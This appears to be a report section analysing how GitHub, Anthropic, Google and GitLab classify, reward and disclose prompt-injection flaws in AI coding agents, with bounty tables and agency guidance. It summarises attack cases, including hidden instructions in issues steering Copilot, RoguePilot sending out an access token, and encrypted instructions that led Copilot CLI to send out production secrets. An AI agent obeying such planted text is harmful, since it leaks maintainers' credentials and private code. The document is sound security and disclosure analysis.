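A sandbox can reduce the number of approval requests, because the agent runs routine commands freely inside it and a person has to decide only when a command needs to run outside it. According to ilsoftware.it, the Copilot app works this way and can offer to run a blocked operation outside the sandbox. The few remaining requests are the risky ones, and they come when the developer wants the task finished. Companies can remove the option to run commands outside the sandbox, but their developers would then have to change the sandbox's rules or run some commands by hand.

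Copilot cloud agent needs few approvals because it works alone until its pull request is ready. GitHub also lets maintainers turn off the approval step for Actions workflows that run on the agent's code. Before doing so, they should make sure that workflows on Copilot's branches can't reach any secrets.

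## Are these attacks treated as product vulnerabilities?

Researchers who report these attacks often regard an assistant that obeys a stranger as a defective product, which the vendor should fix and warn its users about. Vendors often answer that strangers can mislead any language model, and that customers must therefore decide what an assistant may safely read and do. Many of a project's available protections are settings that a maintainer has to find and turn on.

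In several of these cases, the vendor accepted the report, paid the finder and changed the product, but published no warning.

### What GitHub will pay for

GitHub runs a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. GitHub's bounty rules for Copilot exclude reports showing only that untrusted text can influence Copilot's output. A report of prompt injection may earn a reward if it demonstrates a concrete effect on security, such as:

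- gaining extra privileges, or getting around an authorisation check or policy
- exposing data from another customer or another repository
- acting without a confirmation that Copilot should have requested, or bypassing another safety control that GitHub enforces

GitHub doesn't count it as an eligible flaw when an outsider steers the cloud agent through an issue but the agent stays within its assigned repository. The report may qualify if the agent reaches a secret, a repository or a network resource outside that assignment. Insecure code in the agent's pull request doesn't count unless the change gets into a protected branch without the required review.

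To qualify, a researcher reporting a flaw in GitHub's MCP server has to show that the server itself returned data, or performed an action, that the user's token should not allow. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the token gave Claude legitimate access to the private repositories, so that leak would probably not qualify under the current rules. Reports of flaws in the Copilot Chat extension for VS Code go to Microsoft, which owns the extension and has its own programme.

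GitHub (2026) introduced fixed rewards for reports made from 27 July, with higher ones for an invitation-only group:

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher can qualify for the second group with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. If a report leads to a fix but shows no significant security impact, GitHub gives the researcher merchandise instead of money.

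### Why GitHub draws the line at trust

Jarom Brown explained the reasoning in GitHub's *Raising the bar* in May 2026. GitHub hosts more than 600 million repositories and looks for malicious content in them, but it expects users to choose which ones they trust and to review code before running it. Brown calls this "shared responsibility". For attacks that work only when the victim seeks out the attacker's content, such as by cloning a malicious repository or giving hostile text to an AI tool, he places the security boundary at the victim's decision to trust that content.

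GitHub also has a practical reason for a strict rule. Brown reports a sharp rise in submissions that lack a working demonstration or describe attacks that fail under scrutiny, and says some companies have closed their programmes. Anyone can make an assistant say something odd, so paying for that alone would attract many submissions from which GitHub would learn nothing new.

The argument from trust is convincing when a developer runs a stranger's project, but weaker when an agent starts whenever someone opens an issue. The maintainer installed the agent without choosing to trust that particular issue. Maintainers also can't review text that the page hides, or text that an attacker adds after the review, as Adnan Khan did with Copilot. GitHub fixed Khan's attack, and Brown asks for reports of bypassed controls that affect people who have not actively trusted malicious content.

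### The rule applied to earlier cases

Trail of Bits' attack on Copilot would probably earn nothing under these rules, even though it could have given an attacker control of an application's server. The hidden instructions steered the agent within its own repository, the firewall allowed the download, and a maintainer still had to accept the pull request. GitHub treats that acceptance as the maintainer's decision, however well the attacker disguised the change.

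The case for treating RoguePilot as a product vulnerability is much stronger. Copilot followed a link to a file outside the project folder and sent the access token to an outside server, so the attack got past a limit meant to confine the assistant. The flaw might have belonged in Microsoft's programme rather than GitHub's, and Microsoft patched it.

GitLost is harder to classify. The agent published a private repository's README, and exposing another repository's data is on GitHub's list. But someone had given the agent access to that repository, so GitHub could argue the agent never exceeded its permissions. In The Stack's *How one word allowed a security researcher to steal private data*, Noma Security calls prompt injection "a systematic, category-wide vulnerability class". The blog Korben.info instead stresses that very few organisations set up an agent this way.

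The rule also offers little protection to developers who have turned confirmations off. *GitHub Copilot CLI、暗号化プロンプトで開発者の秘密情報を外部送信するサイバー攻撃を研究者が実証* (三村, October 2026) reports that Adversa AI hid encrypted instructions for Copilot's command-line agent, which decrypted them in Autopilot mode and sent out a file of production secrets. GitHub did not treat this as a vulnerability. If Autopilot had already waived the confirmation, the attack did not skip a required one, although the secrets were just as exposed.

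### Three answers to one technique

In the "Comment and Control" attacks, Aonan Guan and his colleagues used much the same technique to steal credentials from three companies' agents, so the companies' replies can be compared more closely. Guan's *Comment And Control* (2026) quotes those replies.

Anthropic rated the flaw in Claude Code Security Review 9.4 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a 0-to-10 scale on which scores of 9.0 and above are critical. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic had first asked Guan whether he could steal anything more sensitive than he had in his original demonstration. He showed that he could, and in November 2025 Anthropic raised the score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100.

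Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company blocked one command he had used and added a warning to review only trusted pull requests. It also recommended that a maintainer approve every run started by an outside contributor. Guan told SecurityWeek that the method should still work in principle with a different command, though he had not attempted a full bypass.

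Google accepted the report on Gemini CLI Action and paid $1,337. It added instructions to the system prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged, according to Guan's update for SecurityWeek. An attacker who got past the new instructions could therefore do as much as before.

GitHub first closed the report on Copilot, calling it a known issue without significant security risk and saying that its staff could not reproduce the attack. Guan responded with parts of Copilot's code, which showed that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. Techzine places the phrase "previously identified architectural limitation" in GitHub's first reply, but Guan quotes it from the final reply, which came with the reward.

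GitHub's phrase described how programs in the same job could read each other's credentials, which GitHub said it was looking for ways to restrict. This is a different problem from a model's inability to tell instructions from data. GitHub can fix the credential access with ordinary engineering, as it did in Agentic Workflows by moving credentials into separate containers.

The rewards are a poor guide to severity. Each company sets its own rates, and Anthropic paid the smallest reward even though it rated the flaw critical. GitHub described its $500 as thanks for a "thoughtful submission" rather than a standard rate based on severity.

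### The answers to Apex and Legit Security

GitHub disagreed that Apex's two findings were vulnerabilities. It called the interception of Copilot's traffic an "abuse issue" and the harmful code that Apex had obtained "off-topic chat responses", according to Nelson. It said it would keep investing in preventing such abuse. Its current bounty rules follow the same approach. Off-topic conversations earn no reward, and GitHub's support staff handle reports of people using more of Copilot than they paid for.

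That answer seems fair for the interception, since Apex redirected only its own traffic. The redirection flaw in Claude Code could expose other developers' keys, and Anthropic did treat it as a vulnerability. *CVE-2025-59536* (Jerry, 2026) gives that flaw a CVSS score of 5.3, well below the 9.4 for Comment and Control.

Apex co-founder Tomer Avni argued that people can always manipulate a language model, however many guardrails a vendor adds. Apex used this to argue for independent security products, but vendors use the same observation to defend themselves.

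According to Legit Security, GitLab confirmed the HTML flaw in Duo as a vulnerability and acknowledged the prompt injection as a security issue. Duo had leaked code from a private project, and a similar leak from another repository could also qualify under GitHub's rules, so GitLab's response doesn't prove that it defines vulnerabilities more broadly than GitHub.

The replies compare as follows:

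| Report | Vendor's classification | Reward | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan, to Anthropic | Critical, CVSS 9.4 | $100 | Blocked one command; added a warning |
| Guan and colleagues, to Google | Accepted; no severity reported | $1,337 | Added instructions to the system prompt |
| Guan, to GitHub | "Architectural limitation" | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
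| Apex, to GitHub | "Off-topic chat responses" and an "abuse issue" | Not reported | No specific fix reported |
| Legit Security, to GitLab | A vulnerability and a security issue | Not reported | Stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that point outside gitlab.com |

### What users lose when a flaw has no listing

By mid-April 2026, after the payments, none of the three companies had published an advisory or obtained a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in the public catalogue. This was Guan's main complaint. He told Lyons that he knew some users had locked their workflows to a vulnerable version, and that without an advisory they might never learn that they were vulnerable or under attack. None of the companies replied to Lyons.

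Security teams rely on CVEs and advisories to find old software. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* explains that a vulnerability scanner will not flag a flaw that has no CVE, and that without an advisory, a team has no record to track. A warning in the documentation reaches people setting up the tool, but someone who installed it months ago has little reason to reread the page.

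The vendors' replies to researchers suggest that their defence is that they have no complete fix to announce. An ordinary advisory lists a version that users can install to remove the flaw. No version of Claude or Copilot prevents prompt injection entirely, and users who updated might wrongly conclude that they were safe. The Next Web notes that the industry has no established system for disclosing flaws in AI agents, which don't fit neatly into a system built around software bugs.

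The lack of a complete fix is a weak reason to publish nothing. Anthropic had changed its tool, so users of the old version lacked a protection that others had. An advisory could have told them to update, limit the agent's tools and replace any exposed credentials, while stating that the underlying weakness remained.

Prompt injection flaws can also get CVEs. GitLab's hidden-prompt leak has one, and so does the flaw that let GitHub Copilot approve its own commands. A flaw can get a CVE even when users have nothing to install. CVE-2026-24301, for example, covers a data leak in Microsoft Copilot (a separate product from GitHub Copilot) that Microsoft fixed on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

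When CVEs are issued only for individual tools, the makers and users of each tool may have to deal separately with a flaw they all share. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) describes researchers who repeatedly asked Anthropic to change how MCP servers start on a user's machine, because they believed the design put as many as 200,000 servers at risk. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was an explicit part of the design. By then, individual tools that used MCP had received 10 high- or critical-severity CVEs for what the researchers considered one flaw.

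The Register's columnist accuses AI companies of pushing the problem onto their customers, but concedes that vendors cannot really fix prompt injection even if they want to. Vendors can still change the defaults. A tool that gives its agent only the commands needed for a review protects customers who never read the warning, whereas Anthropic's fix removed one command and left the agent's access otherwise broad.

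### What governments advise

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability but, like the vendors, doubts that it can be fixed completely. He tells organisations to manage it as a residual risk, one that remains after they have taken precautions. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

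David C, though, wants the developers of these systems to limit the damage by design and record enough activity to notice an attack, instead of leaving the matter to customers. Failed tool calls are worth watching because an attacker will probably need several tries. He compares the situation with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website becomes a command to its database. SQL injection led to a decade of breaches before better defaults and methods made it rare, and he fears a similar wave from carelessly designed AI systems.

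In May 2026 the centre and agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection. The directorate's summary (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks, and keep strict control over their privileges.

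Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes the agencies' call for "developers, vendors and operators" to build layered defences. For a code-hosting platform, that would mean the vendor supplies an agent with narrow permissions and the maintainer thinks carefully before widening them. An agent that reads strangers' issues and has access to a project's publishing password would be hard to reconcile with the agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, whether or not the vendor considers its behaviour a vulnerability.
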